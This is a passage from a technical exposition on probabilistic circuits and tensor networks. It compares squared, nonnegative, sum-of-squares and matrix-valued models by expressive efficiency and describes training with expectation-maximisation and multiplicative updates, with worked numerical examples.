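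### Squaring a deep circuit

Most useful circuits have many layers, and multiplying one out before squaring it would take exponential time. Loconte and colleagues instead square the circuit one layer at a time. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, and the squared layer outputs all the pairwise products of those numbers.

- An input layer with $K$ functions becomes a layer with the $K^2$ products $f_i f_j$.
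- A product layer multiplies two lists entry by entry. Its squared version does the same with the two squared lists.
- A sum layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$. Its squared version uses the Kronecker product $W \otimes W$, which contains every product of two entries of $W$.

The rule for product layers works only if both copies of the circuit split the variables in the same way. Suppose a sum node adds $f(x_1,x_2)\,g(x_3,x_4)$ to $h(x_1,x_3)\,k(x_2,x_4)$. Each product is decomposable, so the unsquared circuit has easy sums. Squaring it creates the cross term

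$$2\,f(x_1,x_2)\,g(x_3,x_4)\,h(x_1,x_3)\,k(x_2,x_4)$$

in which the four variables form a loop, so no product node can divide them into two separate groups. Squaring a decomposable circuit while keeping it decomposable is #P-hard in general, which means that it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

The remedy is a stronger condition called structured decomposability, which requires any two product nodes with the same scope to divide it in the same way. Chains and trees meet this condition because a single tree determines all the splits.

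If the circuit has $L$ layers and the slowest takes time $M$, computing the normaliser or any marginal of the squared circuit takes time of order $LM^2$. A sum layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights, and its squared version has 100 million. Computing $WPW^{\mathsf T}$, where $W$ is the original layer's weight matrix and $P$ is the matrix of pairwise products, gives the same result without writing out all these weights and takes about two million multiplications.

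Negative values also cause a numerical problem. A product of 784 pixel probabilities of 0.1 is $10^{-784}$, far below the smallest number that standard arithmetic can store (about $10^{-308}$). Nonnegative circuits avoid this by storing logarithms and adding values with the log-sum-exp trick, which factors out the largest term first. A negative number has no real logarithm, so Loconte and colleagues store the logarithm of each absolute value, $a_i$, and a separate sign, $s_i$. If $m$ is the largest of the $a_i$, the logarithm of the absolute value of the sum is

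$$m + \ln\Big|\sum_i s_i\, e^{a_i - m}\Big|$$

and the sign is that of the sum inside the bars. To multiply values, one adds their logarithms and multiplies their signs. This prevents underflow, but it cannot restore digits lost to cancellation. If a computer stores 16 digits and two terms agree in the first 12, only about four digits of their difference are reliable.

### What squaring does to a hidden state

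Treating the shared index of a Born machine as a hidden variable changes the model's distribution, as the table in the previous section showed. In a smaller example, no choice of probabilities for the hidden states can restore the original distribution. Suppose a hidden index has two states and an observed variable has two outcomes, with amplitudes (0.6, 0.8) in the first state and (0.6, −0.8) in the second. Each state alone gives the outcomes probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64.

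A Born machine adds the amplitudes over a hidden index and then squares each sum. In an example where the index has two states, the amplitudes are 0.6 and 0.6 for the first outcome and 0.8 and −0.8 for the second. The sums are 1.2 and 0, so the weights are 1.44 and 0, and the second outcome is impossible. Squaring before adding would give weights of 0.72 and 1.28, which normalise to probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64. If the index were a hidden variable with probability $p$ of being in its first state, the second outcome would have probability $0.64p + 0.64(1-p) = 0.64$ for every $p$. The Born machine gives it zero, so the states of the index have no probabilities of their own.

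What matters is whether the sum over an index comes inside or outside the square. One can write both kinds of hidden variable in a single formula:

$$p(x) \propto \sum_u \Big|\sum_w c(x,u,w)\Big|^2$$

The model sums over $w$ inside the square, so contributions from different values of $w$ can cancel. It sums over $u$ outside the square, so each value of $u$ adds a nonnegative amount. Dividing that amount by the total over all values of $u$ gives the probability of $u$ given $x$.

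Suppose the two states above are the values of $w$ when $u=1$. When $u=2$, let both values of $w$ have amplitudes (0.6, 0.8). Summing the amplitudes over $w$ and squaring gives the two outcomes weights of (1.44, 0) for $u=1$ and (1.44, 2.56) for $u=2$. Before any observation, $u=1$ has probability 1.44/5.44, or about 26%. This rises to 50% if the first outcome is observed and falls to zero if the second is. These calculations don't give a probability for $w$.

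A nonnegative model sums over all its hidden variables outside the square, since each term is the square of its square root. A Born machine sums over all of them inside the square, and several other architectures sum over some inside and others outside.

### Locally purified states

In a locally purified state, each table of the chain has an additional index $\beta_i$, and the model sums over these indices outside the square. Glasser and colleagues adapted it from methods for simulating quantum systems. It can be written as

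$$W(x) = \sum_{\beta_1,\dots,\beta_N}\Big|\sum_{\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_{N-1}} A_1^{\beta_1,\alpha_1}(x_1)\cdots A_N^{\beta_N,\alpha_{N-1}}(x_N)\Big|^2$$

If each $\beta_i$ has only one value, this is an ordinary Born machine. If each $\beta_i$ is a copy of the shared index to its right, fixing the $\beta$'s fixes every shared index, so no terms can cancel and the model is a nonnegative chain. With $\mu$ values for each $\beta_i$, the sum can have $\mu^N$ squares, but the same sweep still computes it exactly. In the quantum version, the $\beta$'s correspond to unmeasured particles beside the visible ones.

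In a locally purified state, the $\beta$'s have probabilities given the data, but the $\alpha$'s do not. The model is a Born machine over the $x$'s and $\beta$'s together, so one can compute the probability of any $\beta_i$. But the $\beta$'s are less readable than the states of a hidden Markov model, where knowing the current state makes the past independent of the future. The $\alpha$'s connect neighbouring positions and can carry influence from $\beta_1$ to $\beta_3$ even when $\beta_2$ is known, so there is generally no transition table to read.

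### Sums of squares

A simpler design adds up a moderate number of separate squared circuits. Loconte, Mengel and Vergari (2024), in *Sum of Squares Circuits*, define it as

$$p(x) \propto \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i(x)^2$$

where all the circuits must split the variables in the same way. The readable hidden variable is $i$, the choice of square. If square $i$ has normaliser $Z_i$, then its probability is $Z_i$ divided by the sum of all the normalisers. A reader can treat the model as a mixture of $k$ distributions and assign each record to them with probabilities. Inside each one, the hidden states remain unreadable.

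A squared circuit with complex parameters is a special case of a sum of squares, with two real squares, because the squared magnitude of $a + bi$ is $a^2 + b^2$. In the amplitude example, changing the second state to $(0.6i, 0.8i)$ gives weights of (0.72, 1.28) even when the model adds before squaring, because a real number and an imaginary number cannot cancel.

Some functions with negative parameters are never negative but still can't be written as sums of squares. One example is Motzkin's polynomial, $1 + x^4y^2 + x^2y^4 - 3x^2y^2$. It is never negative because the average of its first three terms is at least their geometric mean, $x^2y^2$, but it is not a sum of squared polynomials. Loconte and colleagues extend the example to any number of variables, for circuits whose input nodes are polynomials. If every variable has finitely many values, a sum of squares can represent any distribution,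 though it may need one square for each possible combination of values.

Loconte and colleagues multiply a sum of squares by a nonnegative circuit to obtain more squares without listing them. The circuit's hidden states still have probabilities, because each contributes a nonnegative weight, but those probabilities also depend on the sum of squares, so they can no longer be read directly from the circuit. Suppose two branches each have a weight of 0.5, and the first always produces outcome 1 and the second outcome 2. If the sum of squares is 1.44 for outcome 1 and 0.36 for outcome 2, the branches have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 after normalization.

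### Inception circuits

An Inception circuit uses the formula with $u$ and $w$ directly and can have both kinds of hidden variable throughout a deep circuit. Only the $u$'s have probabilities. With only $u$'s, it reduces to a nonnegative circuit, and with only $w$'s, to a squared circuit. Like a locally purified state, it can represent exponentially many squares with few parameters.

This flexibility makes Inception circuits slow to train. For a squared circuit, $\ln c(x)^2$ is $2\ln|c(x)|$, so evaluating a record takes one pass through the unsquared circuit. An Inception circuit sums many squares, so the logarithm doesn't simplify. There are too many squares to evaluate separately, so the computation has to carry pairwise products through the circuit for every record. The table gives the order of the worst-case computation for a circuit with $n$ edges.

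| Model | Hidden variables with probabilities | Weight of one record | Normaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonnegative | all | $n$ | $n$ |
| Squared | none | $n$ | $n^2$ |
| Sum of $k$ squares | the choice of square | $kn$ | $kn^2$ |
| Nonnegative circuit with $m$ edges times a sum of $k$ squares | those in the nonnegative circuit, and the choice of square | $m + kn$ | $mkn^2$ |
| Inception | those outside the square | $n^2$ | $n^2$ |

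With 1,000 edges and a batch of 256 records, a squared circuit needs on the order of 1.3 million operations, and an Inception circuit needs 257 million. Circuits built in layers need fewer operations than these worst cases, but squared and Inception circuits still differ in how they handle individual records.

### Positive semidefinite models

Another way to write a sum of squares uses a positive semidefinite matrix, which is a symmetric matrix $A$ for which $v^{\mathsf T}Av$ is never negative, whatever the vector $v$. The model is

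$$p(x) \propto c(x)^{\mathsf T} A\, c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is a list of signed functions. In the original version, each function measures the similarity between $x$ and one data point, while later versions use circuits. If $A$ has eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ and eigenvectors $v_k$, the output equals $\sum_k \lambda_k (v_k^{\mathsf T}c(x))^2$. The model is therefore a sum of squares, and Loconte and colleagues prove that one can convert either form into the other in polynomial time. A matrix with only one nonzero eigenvalue gives a single squared model.

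The readable hidden variable is again the choice of square, but different sets of squares can give the same distribution. For example, squaring each entry of the amplitudes (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) and adding the results gives (0.72, 1.28). The amplitudes (0.849, 0) and (0, 1.131) give the same total. In the first version, each hidden state has probability 0.5 whatever the outcome. In the second, the hidden state is a copy of the outcome. Someone reading the parameters would see two different explanations, but no data could distinguish them. The second set of amplitudes is a rotation of the first, and such a rotation never changes a sum of squares. A nonnegative model can also have alternative factors, but their entries must all be nonnegative, which rules out most rotations.

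Another design puts the positive semidefinite units at the inputs of a nonnegative circuit instead of at its output. This keeps more of the model readable, because all the sum nodes above the inputs are ordinary hidden variables and cancellation happens only within the input distributions.

### Circuits that carry matrices

Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *A Quantum Information Theoretic Approach to Tractable Probabilistic Models*, puts a positive semidefinite matrix at every node instead of a number. At the inputs, each variable has one matrix for each of its values, and these matrices sum to the identity. Going up the circuit, each node combines two matrices with a Kronecker product and then applies an operation of the form $\sum_j K_j O K_j^*$, where the star means the conjugate transpose. This operation keeps the matrix positive semidefinite, and the $K_j$ must be chosen so that it also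 maps the identity to the identity. At the top, the probability is

$$p(x) = \mathrm{Tr}[O(x)\,\rho]$$

where the trace, Tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries and $\rho$ is a positive semidefinite matrix with trace 1. Summing $O(x)$ over all inputs gives the identity, so the probabilities already sum to 1 and the model needs no separate normaliser.

For example, a single variable with two values could have the matrices

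$$O(1)=\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix},\qquad O(2)=\begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.48\\-0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}$$

If $\rho$ has 0.5 in both diagonal entries and zero elsewhere, each value has probability 0.5. This is an ordinary mixture of two equally likely hidden states, one of which gives the first value with probability 0.36 and the other with probability 0.64. If all four entries of $\rho$ are 0.5, the probabilities become 0.98 and 0.02. The off-diagonal entries introduce cancellation, so the mixture no longer describes the model.

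The diagonal entries of a circuit's matrices behave like the probabilities of hidden states. Zuidberg Dos Martires shows that a circuit whose matrices are all diagonal is an ordinary nonnegative circuit, so every hidden variable is readable. If each node's matrix comes from a single vector of amplitudes, the circuit is a positive semidefinite circuit, and only the choice of square at the top is readable. Block-diagonal matrices correspond to the product of a nonnegative circuit and a sum of squares. In that case the choice of block has a probability, but contributions from states within a block can still cancel.

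The paper motivates these circuits partly by claiming that nonnegative circuits cannot model negative correlations, but the earlier example of two variables that always differ shows that they can. A stronger reason to use the matrix circuits is that they do not need structured decomposability. Their matrices are positive semidefinite at every node, so we need not multiply two copies of the circuit, and a sum node can combine products that split the variables differently. Zuidberg Dos Martires conjectures that this freedom allows exponentially smaller models. The branches of a sum node have nonnegative weights that sum to 1, so the choice of branch is a readable hidden variable even when the matrices below it are not diagonal. The matrices require more computation, since the Kronecker product of two 10 × 10 matrices has 10,000 entries, whereas an ordinary circuit combining two lists of 10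 numbers computes at most 100 products.

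## Which needs fewer parameters, a nonnegative model or a squared one?

Which model needs fewer parameters depends on the distribution. Some distributions have a small squared model but need a very large nonnegative one, and for others the reverse is true. This is a comparison of expressive efficiency, which is how small a model of a given class can be while representing a given distribution exactly.

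When each variable has finitely many values, all the classes compared below are universal, meaning they can represent every distribution at some size. With 30 binary variables, for example, a chain with bond dimension 32,768 can represent any distribution, whether its entries are nonnegative or its output is squared. But a chain that large has more entries than the table of a billion probabilities it is supposed to replace. Loconte and colleagues therefore study expressive efficiency, asking whether the size of a model grows polynomially or exponentially with the number of variables.

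### Three kinds of rank

With two variables, the chain is a product of two matrices, and the smallest possible bond dimension depends on which values their entries can take.

- If the entries can have any sign, it is the ordinary rank of the table.
- If the entries must be nonnegative, it is the nonnegative rank.
- If the model squares its output, it is the square-root rank, which is the lowest rank that any choice of signs (or complex phases) gives to the table of amplitudes.

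Suppose each of two variables is one of four positions around a ring, and $x_2$ is equally likely to be the same position as $x_1$ or the next one along. The table is

$$T=\frac18\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\0&1&1&0\\0&0&1&1\\1&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Row 4 equals row 1 minus row 2 plus row 3, and the first three rows are independent, so the rank is 3.

The nonnegative rank is 4. In a nonnegative model, the table is a sum of components, one for each hidden state, and each component is a nonnegative column times a nonnegative row. Nothing can cancel, so a component must be zero wherever the table is zero. The table has four ones on its diagonal. A component that was positive at both (1,1) and (2,2) would also be positive at (2,1), where the table is zero. For the same reason, no component can be positive at any other pair of diagonal entries, so each of the four ones needs its own hidden state.

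A squared model needs a bond dimension of only 3. Every entry of the table is 0 or 1/8, so with positive signs the amplitudes are 0 or $1/\sqrt8$, and their table is a multiple of the original with the same rank, 3. No choice of signs lowers the rank below 3, because the first nonzero entries of the first three rows are in different columns.

The squared model has 24 entries and the nonnegative one has 32, but the table itself has only 16, so the squared model's advantage has no practical value at this size. The theorems below describe how such gaps grow.

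Very small changes to a table can reverse the result, as two examples from Glasser and colleagues show:

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&1\\1&0&1\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&1&1\\1&0&1\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

In $B$, the first row is the sum of the other two, so a nonnegative model needs only two hidden states. A real squared model needs a bond dimension of 3. With a bond dimension of 2, the first row of amplitudes would have to combine the other two rows with coefficients of 1 or −1, and no such combination gives $\sqrt2$ in the first column. $C$ replaces the 2 in $B$ with a 4, which raises the rank to 3, so a nonnegative model needs three hidden states. But taking the square root of every entry of $C$ gives $B$, which has rank 2, so the squared model is smaller, with a bond dimension of 2.

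### Where squared models are smaller

These ranks also give lower bounds for long chains. If we cut a chain in the middle and make a table with a row for each setting of the left half and a column for each setting of the right half, the bond dimension at the cut must be at least the corresponding rank of the table.

Let $2N$ binary variables encode two whole numbers, $i$ and $j$, in $N$ bits each, and let the probability be proportional to $(i-j)^2$. The amplitude can be $i-j$, which a chain can compute by passing along a running total. This takes a bond dimension of 2, one value for the total and one for the constant 1.

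A nonnegative chain needs a bond dimension of at least $N$. The table is zero exactly where $i=j$. Each number has a list of the hidden states that can produce it as the value of $i$. If $i$ and $j$ are different, some hidden state must produce the pair $(i,j)$. That state is on the list for $i$ but can't be on the list for $j$, because it would then give the forbidden pair $(j,j)$ a positive probability. So different numbers have different lists. With $k$ hidden states there are only $2^k$ possible lists, and there are $2^N$ numbers, so $k$ is at least $N$. For 200 binary variables, the squared chain has bond dimension 2, while the nonnegative chain needs at least 100.

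This lower bound grows only in proportion to the number of variables. The unique-disjointness function gives an exponential gap. Let $a$ and $b$ be two lists of $\ell$ yes-or-no answers, and let $m$ be the number of questions answered yes in both. The weight is $(1-m)^2$, which is zero only when $m=1$. The amplitude $1-m=1-\sum_k a_k b_k$ is a sum of $\ell+1$ terms, so a squared model that puts all of $a$ before all of $b$ needs a bond dimension of at most $\ell+1$.

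In a nonnegative model, every hidden state must assign zero probability to all pairs of lists with $m=1$. A result of Kaibel and Weltge implies that such a state can assign positive probability to less than a fraction $2^{-\ell/2}$ of the pairs with $m=0$. The model therefore needs more than $2^{\ell/2}$ states. For 100 questions, this lower bound is about $10^{15}$ states, compared with 101 states for the squared model.

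However, this gap depends on the order of the variables. If each $a_k$ is next to $b_k$, a nonnegative chain can simply count the matches, using $\ell+1$ hidden states. To rule out every such arrangement, researchers define the function on a graph with an edge set $E$ and one binary variable for each vertex:

$$\text{UDISJ}(X)=\Big(1-\sum_{uv\in E}X_uX_v\Big)^2$$

They use an expander, a graph with few edges at each vertex in which any division of the vertices into two large groups cuts many edges. However a model splits the variables, many pairs then end up on opposite sides. In their work on subtractive mixtures, Loconte and colleagues proved that a squared circuit of size $O(d^2)$ can represent a function of this type over $d$ variables, while any structured-decomposable nonnegative circuit has size at least $2^{\Omega(d)}$. (Here $O$ gives an upper bound on growth and $\Omega$ a lower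 bound, both up to constant factors.)

Leslie Valiant had already proved in 1979, for circuits in general, that some polynomials with only positive coefficients have small circuits with subtraction but need circuits of size $2^{\Omega(\sqrt n)}$ without it. His example has one term for each perfect matching of a planar graph, which is a way to pair up all its vertices along edges. He also showed that any efficient computation of this kind can be done with a single subtraction.

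Cavalar, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Negations are powerful even in small depth*, strengthened the lower bound to $2^{\Omega(n)}$, using a polynomial whose coefficients are the values of the unique-disjointness function. Multiplying out the square gives

$$1-2\sum_{uv\in E}X_uX_v+\Big(\sum_{uv\in E}X_uX_v\Big)^2$$

The corresponding circuit adds the positive parts and subtracts the middle one. It has three layers (sums, products and a final sum) and size $O(n^3)$. A smooth and decomposable nonnegative circuit computes exactly this kind of polynomial, so the bound applies to it even if it splits the variables differently in different places. The earlier bound for nonnegative circuits required structured decomposability, but the new result shows that more flexible nonnegative circuits cannot avoid the problem either.

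### Where nonnegative models are smaller

Suppose instead that the probability is proportional to $i+j$, where $i$ and $j$ run from 1 to $2^N$ and each has $N$ bits. A nonnegative chain can represent this with two hidden states. The model picks one bit with probability proportional to its place value, sets it to 1, and chooses the other bits by fair coin flips. With some small probability, it picks no bit and flips a coin for all of them. The hidden state records whether the pick has already happened.

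A real squared model needs amplitudes of $\pm\sqrt{i+j}$, and no choice of signs gives a table of low rank. To see why, choose rows and columns so that the odd primes lie along the diagonal and the entry for the primes $p_a$ and $p_b$ is their average. The smallest case is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

The determinant of its amplitudes is $\pm\sqrt{15}\pm4$, which cannot be zero. Each further prime adds a row and a column. The new prime $p$ is larger than every other entry, so $\sqrt p$ appears in the new determinant only once, multiplied by the previous determinant. The other terms come from square roots of smaller whole numbers, and adding, multiplying and dividing these roots can never give $\sqrt p$. So if the previous determinant is nonzero, the new one is too, and the rank keeps growing.

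Glasser and colleagues give the lower bound as $\pi(2^{N+1})$, the number of primes up to $2^{N+1}$. The bound is 6 for six binary variables ($N=3$) and 309 for twenty ($N=10$), while the nonnegative chain needs a bond dimension of 2 in both cases. The bound grows almost as fast as $2^N$, the largest bond dimension any chain over these variables could need.

In *On the Relationship Between Monotone and Squared Probabilistic Circuits*, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) extended the result from chains to all structured-decomposable circuits. Their function weights each setting of $n$ bits by one plus the number the bits encode. A nonnegative circuit of linear size computes it, but a real squared circuit needs size $2^{\Omega(n)}$. Loconte, Mengel and Vergari independently proved the same separation with a similar family of functions.

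A squared model can need more parameters than a nonnegative one, even though it allows negative weights, because squaring is itself a restriction. Wang and Van den Broeck point out that many circuits with nonnegative outputs, including many with only nonnegative weights, are not the square of any small circuit.

### Real and complex parameters

The argument from primes depends on the amplitudes being real. With complex amplitudes, any sum of two nonnegative numbers is a squared magnitude:

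$$a+b=\big|\sqrt a+i\sqrt b\,\big|^2$$

For two variables with $d$ values each, Glasser and colleagues use the primes to build a table with a complex square-root rank of 2 and a real square-root rank of $d$. The corresponding table of complex amplitudes has rank 2 because each entry is a function of the row plus a function of the column.

Extending this to many binary variables is harder because the chain would also have to compute $\sqrt a$ from the bits of $a$, which is the same difficulty again. Glasser and colleagues avoid it with an encoding that gives each row and each column its own binary variable. When exactly one row variable and one column variable are on, the chain outputs the corresponding entry of the table. For $2N$ variables, the complex bond dimension is 2 and the real one is at least $N$. This gap grows without limit as $N$ increases, while using complex entries only doubles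 the number of parameters.

Complex squared models can still need a larger bond dimension than nonnegative ones. In one example, a table has a row and a column for each of the seven nonempty subsets of three objects, and each entry is the number of objects that the two subsets share. A nonnegative model needs only three hidden states, one for each object, but Glasser and colleagues prove that a complex squared model needs a bond dimension of at least 4. They conjecture that this gap can also grow without limit. A proof would require a family of tables whose nonnegative rank stays fixed while the complex square-root rank keeps growing.

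### How the classes compare

The table collects these results for chains, including locally purified states, which sum over some indices inside the square and others outside it. Each row starts with a distribution represented by the kind of chain named on the left, with bond dimension $r$. The other columns give the bond dimension that is always enough to represent the same distribution with a different kind of chain. "No limit" means that, in some family of distributions, $r$ stays fixed while the other bond dimension grows without bound.

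| Given a chain that is | Nonnegative | Real squared | Complex squared | Real locally purified | Signed, not squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonnegative | $r$ | no limit | no limit (conjecture) | $r$ | $r$ |
| Real squared | no limit | $r$ | $r$ | $r$ | $r^2$ |
| Complex squared | no limit | no limit | $r$ | $2r$ | $r^2$ |
| Real locally purified | no limit | no limit | no limit (conjecture) | $r$ | $r^2$ |
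| Signed, not squared | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit | $r$ |

Locally purified states are the safest choice among the chains that are valid by construction, because they never need a much larger bond dimension than a nonnegative or squared chain and sometimes need a far smaller one. However, each of their tables has an extra index, so they can have more parameters at the same bond dimension.

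The last row concerns signed chains whose outputs happen to be nonnegative, although it is unclear how to keep them nonnegative during training. The four-by-four table at the start is one example. Its entries are the distances from each corner of a unit square to the line through each side, so every side has two corners at distance 0 and two at distance 1. For a regular polygon with more sides, the table of distances still has rank 3, because the distance from a line depends linearly on a corner's two coordinates and a constant. For a pentagon, the nonnegative rank is 5. As the number of corners grows, even a locally purified state needs a bond dimension that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of that number. For $2N$ binary variables, the signed chain needs a bond dimension of 3, while all the others need one that grows at least linearly with $N$.

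The results for circuits are similar. Wang and Van den Broeck show that Inception circuits are strictly more efficient than both nonnegative and squared circuits. Loconte, Mengel and Vergari prove that a sum of squares can be exponentially smaller than either of those. One example has two independent groups of variables, one with the unique-disjointness distribution and the other with the binary sum. Fixing the values in one group turns a small circuit for both groups into a small circuit for the other group. A small nonnegative circuit would therefore give a small one for unique disjointness, and a small squared circuit would give a small one for the binary sum, but neither exists. A short sum of squares can represent the whole distribution, because the binary sum is a mixture with one component for each bit and one for the constant, and each component times the unique-disjointness function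 is a square.

A small nonnegative circuit may not convert to a small sum of squares if the squares are listed one by one. The obvious conversion uses one square for each joint setting of the hidden variables, and a deep circuit has exponentially many such settings. Inception circuits and locally purified states avoid this problem.

Signed structured-decomposable circuits include all of these classes. Loconte and colleagues show that they are exactly the differences of two sums of squares. One direction follows from a simple identity for any circuit $c$:

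$$c=\Big(\frac{c+1}{2}\Big)^2-\Big(\frac{c-1}{2}\Big)^2$$

The polygons show that a signed chain with nonnegative outputs can be smaller than any locally purified state for the same distribution. Their lower bound grows only linearly with the number of variables, so it does not settle whether the gap can be exponential.

### What happens with approximate models

Most of these theorems are about exact representation. A trained model only needs to approximate the distribution, and Glasser and colleagues describe the effect of approximation as an open problem.

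For the binary sum, nearly all of the difference disappears if the squared model only has to approximate the distribution. An exact real squared chain over six binary variables needs a bond dimension of at least 6, but a chain with bond dimension 2 and amplitude $i+j+7$ has an expected NLL only 0.0013 nats above the minimum. With the amplitude $i+j+0.8\times2^N$, this excess stays near 0.002 nats however large $N$ is, even though the exact bond dimension grows exponentially. The exact bound depends on the arithmetic of square roots, which has little to do with how close two distributions are.

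Kubjas, Robeva and Sturmfels (2015), in *Fixed Points of the EM Algorithm and Nonnegative Rank Boundaries*, studied the four-by-four table with its ones replaced by a number $a$ and its zeros by a smaller number $b$. The nonnegative rank stays at 4 as long as $b<(\sqrt2-1)a$. A nonnegative model therefore needs four states even with a good deal of noise, until the eight unlikely combinations together have about 29% of the total probability. A squared model needs a bond dimension of only 3 throughout.

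Kubjas and colleagues also give formulas for the best three-state models. For the original table, with $b=0$, the best NLL with three states is 2.210 nats, while four states reach the minimum of 2.079. The difference of 0.131 nats is about a hundred times the corresponding difference for the binary sum over six variables. Each of the eight three-state models tied for best assigns a twelfth of its probability to combinations that never occur.

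They also fitted nonnegative models to random data tables and recorded how often the best fit was on the boundary of the set of possible models. If negative factors were allowed, a small change could generally improve a best fit on the boundary, but not one in the interior. With three hidden states, the best fit was on the boundary for 4.4% of four-by-four tables and 85% of eight-by-eight tables. With five states, it was on the boundary for 96% of eight-by-eight tables. Nonnegativity thus usually restricts the fit once the table is much larger than the number of states, though these percentages do not show how much it lowers the likelihood.

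Glasser and colleagues fitted each kind of chain to 50 random distributions in the form of 20 × 20 tables and 50 more over eight binary variables, minimising the divergence from the target. Complex squared chains and locally purified states came closer to the target than nonnegative chains and real squared chains, both at equal bond dimension and at an equal number of real parameters. The advantage of complex parameters is therefore not limited to specially built examples, although random distributions have none of the structure of real data.

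The lower-bound proof of Cavalar and colleagues for unique disjointness uses only the positions of the zeros. It therefore rules out any small nonnegative circuit with exactly those zeros, whatever its positive values, but it does not rule out a small circuit that gives a tiny probability to the settings that should have probability zero.

### Exact marginals without a small circuit

All the models in this section allow exact marginals, and all are circuits or convert easily into circuits. Broadrick, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* that some distributions over binary variables have efficient marginals but no small circuit, even with negative weights and without requiring decomposability. Their result assumes that some counting problems have no efficient algorithm (FP ≠ #P). This assumption follows from the better-known P ≠ NP.

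Every function of $n$ binary variables equals exactly one multilinear polynomial $p$, in which no variable appears with a power above 1. The average of $p$ over all inputs of zeros and ones is its value when every variable is 1/2. A circuit for $p$ therefore gives the sum over all inputs in one evaluation, as $2^n\,p(1/2,\dots,1/2)$. Setting the observed variables to their values and the rest to 1/2 gives a marginal in the same way.

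Broadrick and colleagues then show that a small circuit can also efficiently compute harder sums, such as the total probability of all inputs with exactly $k$ ones. They construct a function whose ordinary marginals are easy to compute but for which this sum is hard, so the function cannot have a small circuit.

The result means that even the signed circuits at the top of the hierarchy do not include every distribution with efficient marginals. A future class of models could be more compact and still allow exact marginals, but it would have to give up other exact sums that circuits provide. One of these is marginalisation with virtual evidence, in which each variable has a weight for each of its values instead of a fixed value. Broadrick and colleagues prove that if an algorithm can do this efficiently using only exact arithmetic on real numbers, the function must have small circuits.

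## How are nonnegative models trained?

Training a nonnegative model means lowering its NLL while keeping every parameter at zero or above. A plain gradient step can make a parameter negative. For example, subtracting 0.05 from an entry of 0.02 gives −0.03, and the model may then no longer be a distribution. Four methods are commonly used to prevent this. Expectation-maximisation and multiplicative updates keep the parameters nonnegative at every step. Projected gradient descent takes a plain gradient step, then replaces any negative values with nonnegative ones. Reparameterisation computes the nonnegative parameters from other numbers that can have any sign, and the optimiser updates those numbers instead.

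### Expectation-maximisation

Expectation-maximisation (EM) fits these models by estimating the hidden variables, because fitting would be easy if the data included them. Suppose someone repeatedly picks one of two coins at random, tosses it three times and records only the results. If we also knew which coin was used each time, the best estimate of each coin's probability of heads would be the fraction of its tosses that landed heads. EM instead calculates the probability that each coin produced each set of three tosses, uses those probabilities as weights when computing the fractions, and repeats with the new estimates.

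Suppose each coin has a weight of 0.5, and their head probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4. The data are one draw of three heads and one of three tails. The first half of the step (the E-step) computes each coin's responsibility for each draw, which is the probability that the draw came from that coin. For the three heads, the first coin contributes 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.256 and the second 0.5 × 0.4³ = 0.032, so the first coin's responsibility is 0.256 / 0.288 = 0.889. For the three tails, the contributions are 0.004 and 0.108, so the first coin's responsibility is 0.036.

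The second half (the M-step) treats these responsibilities as fractional counts. The first coin's new weight is their average, 0.462. That coin has 2.667 expected heads in 2.774 expected tosses, so its new head probability is 0.961. The second coin has 0.333 expected heads in 3.226 tosses, which gives 0.103. Each new parameter is a ratio of nonnegative counts, so EM needs no projection. The NLL falls from 1.717 to 0.918, and a second step brings it to 0.695. The minimum is ln 2, or 0.693, and occurs when one coin always lands heads and the other always lands tails.

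An EM step can never raise the NLL. For any probabilities $q_k$ over the hidden states, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\ln \sum_k w_k\,p_k(x) \;\ge\; \sum_k q_k \ln\frac{w_k\,p_k(x)}{q_k}$$

and the two sides are equal when the $q_k$ are the current responsibilities. The M-step maximises the right side, summed over the data, which is easy because the logarithm splits each product into separate terms. The left side must rise at least as much.

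The same method works for larger models. In a circuit, the responsibilities are the branch probabilities from the upward and downward passes described earlier. Adding them up over the data and dividing by the total for the node gives the new weights. For chains, *Non-negative Tensor Mixture Learning for Discrete Density Estimation* (Ghalamkari, Hinrich and Mørup, 2024) derives an M-step that updates every table at once. Each new entry is the expected count of its combination of left index, symbol and right index, divided by the expected count of the right index alone. The amount of computation grows with the number of records, not with the size of the full probability table.

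EM depends on hidden states having probabilities, so it does not carry over directly to a Born machine.

### Multiplicative updates

Nonnegative matrix factorisation approximates a nonnegative data matrix $V$ by a product $WH$ of two smaller nonnegative matrices. Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, measure the error with a generalised Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

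$$D(V\,\|\,WH)=\sum_{i,j}\Big(V_{ij}\ln\frac{V_{ij}}{(WH)_{ij}}-V_{ij}+(WH)_{ij}\Big)$$

They lower it by multiplying each entry of $H$ by a nonnegative factor:

$$H_{kj}\;\leftarrow\; H_{kj}\,\frac{\sum_i W_{ik}\,V_{ij}/(WH)_{ij}}{\sum_i W_{ik}}$$

The factor is a weighted average of the ratios of data to model, so an entry grows if the model's values are too low where that entry affects them most. The rule for $W$ has the same form.

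For example, if $W$ is fixed with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) and the data is the single column (6, 2), the exact solution is $h=(2,0)$. If training starts from $h=(1,1)$, the model's column is (4, 4) and the ratios of data to model are 1.5 and 0.5. The update multiplies the entries of $h$ by (3 × 1.5 + 0.5)/4 = 1.25 and (1.5 + 3 × 0.5)/4 = 0.75, so the new $h$ is (1.25, 0.75). The divergence falls from 1.05 to 0.61.

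Probabilistic latent semantic analysis, a method for finding topics in text, optimises the same objective. It treats each occurrence of a word as a record with a word $i$ and a document $j$, and models their joint distribution as $p_{ij}=\sum_k \lambda_k a_{ik} b_{kj}$, where $k$ is a hidden topic. Let $V_{ij}$ count how often word $i$ occurs in document $j$, and let $N$ be the total count. If we write $WH$ as a total $s$ times a table $p$ that sums to 1, the divergence becomes

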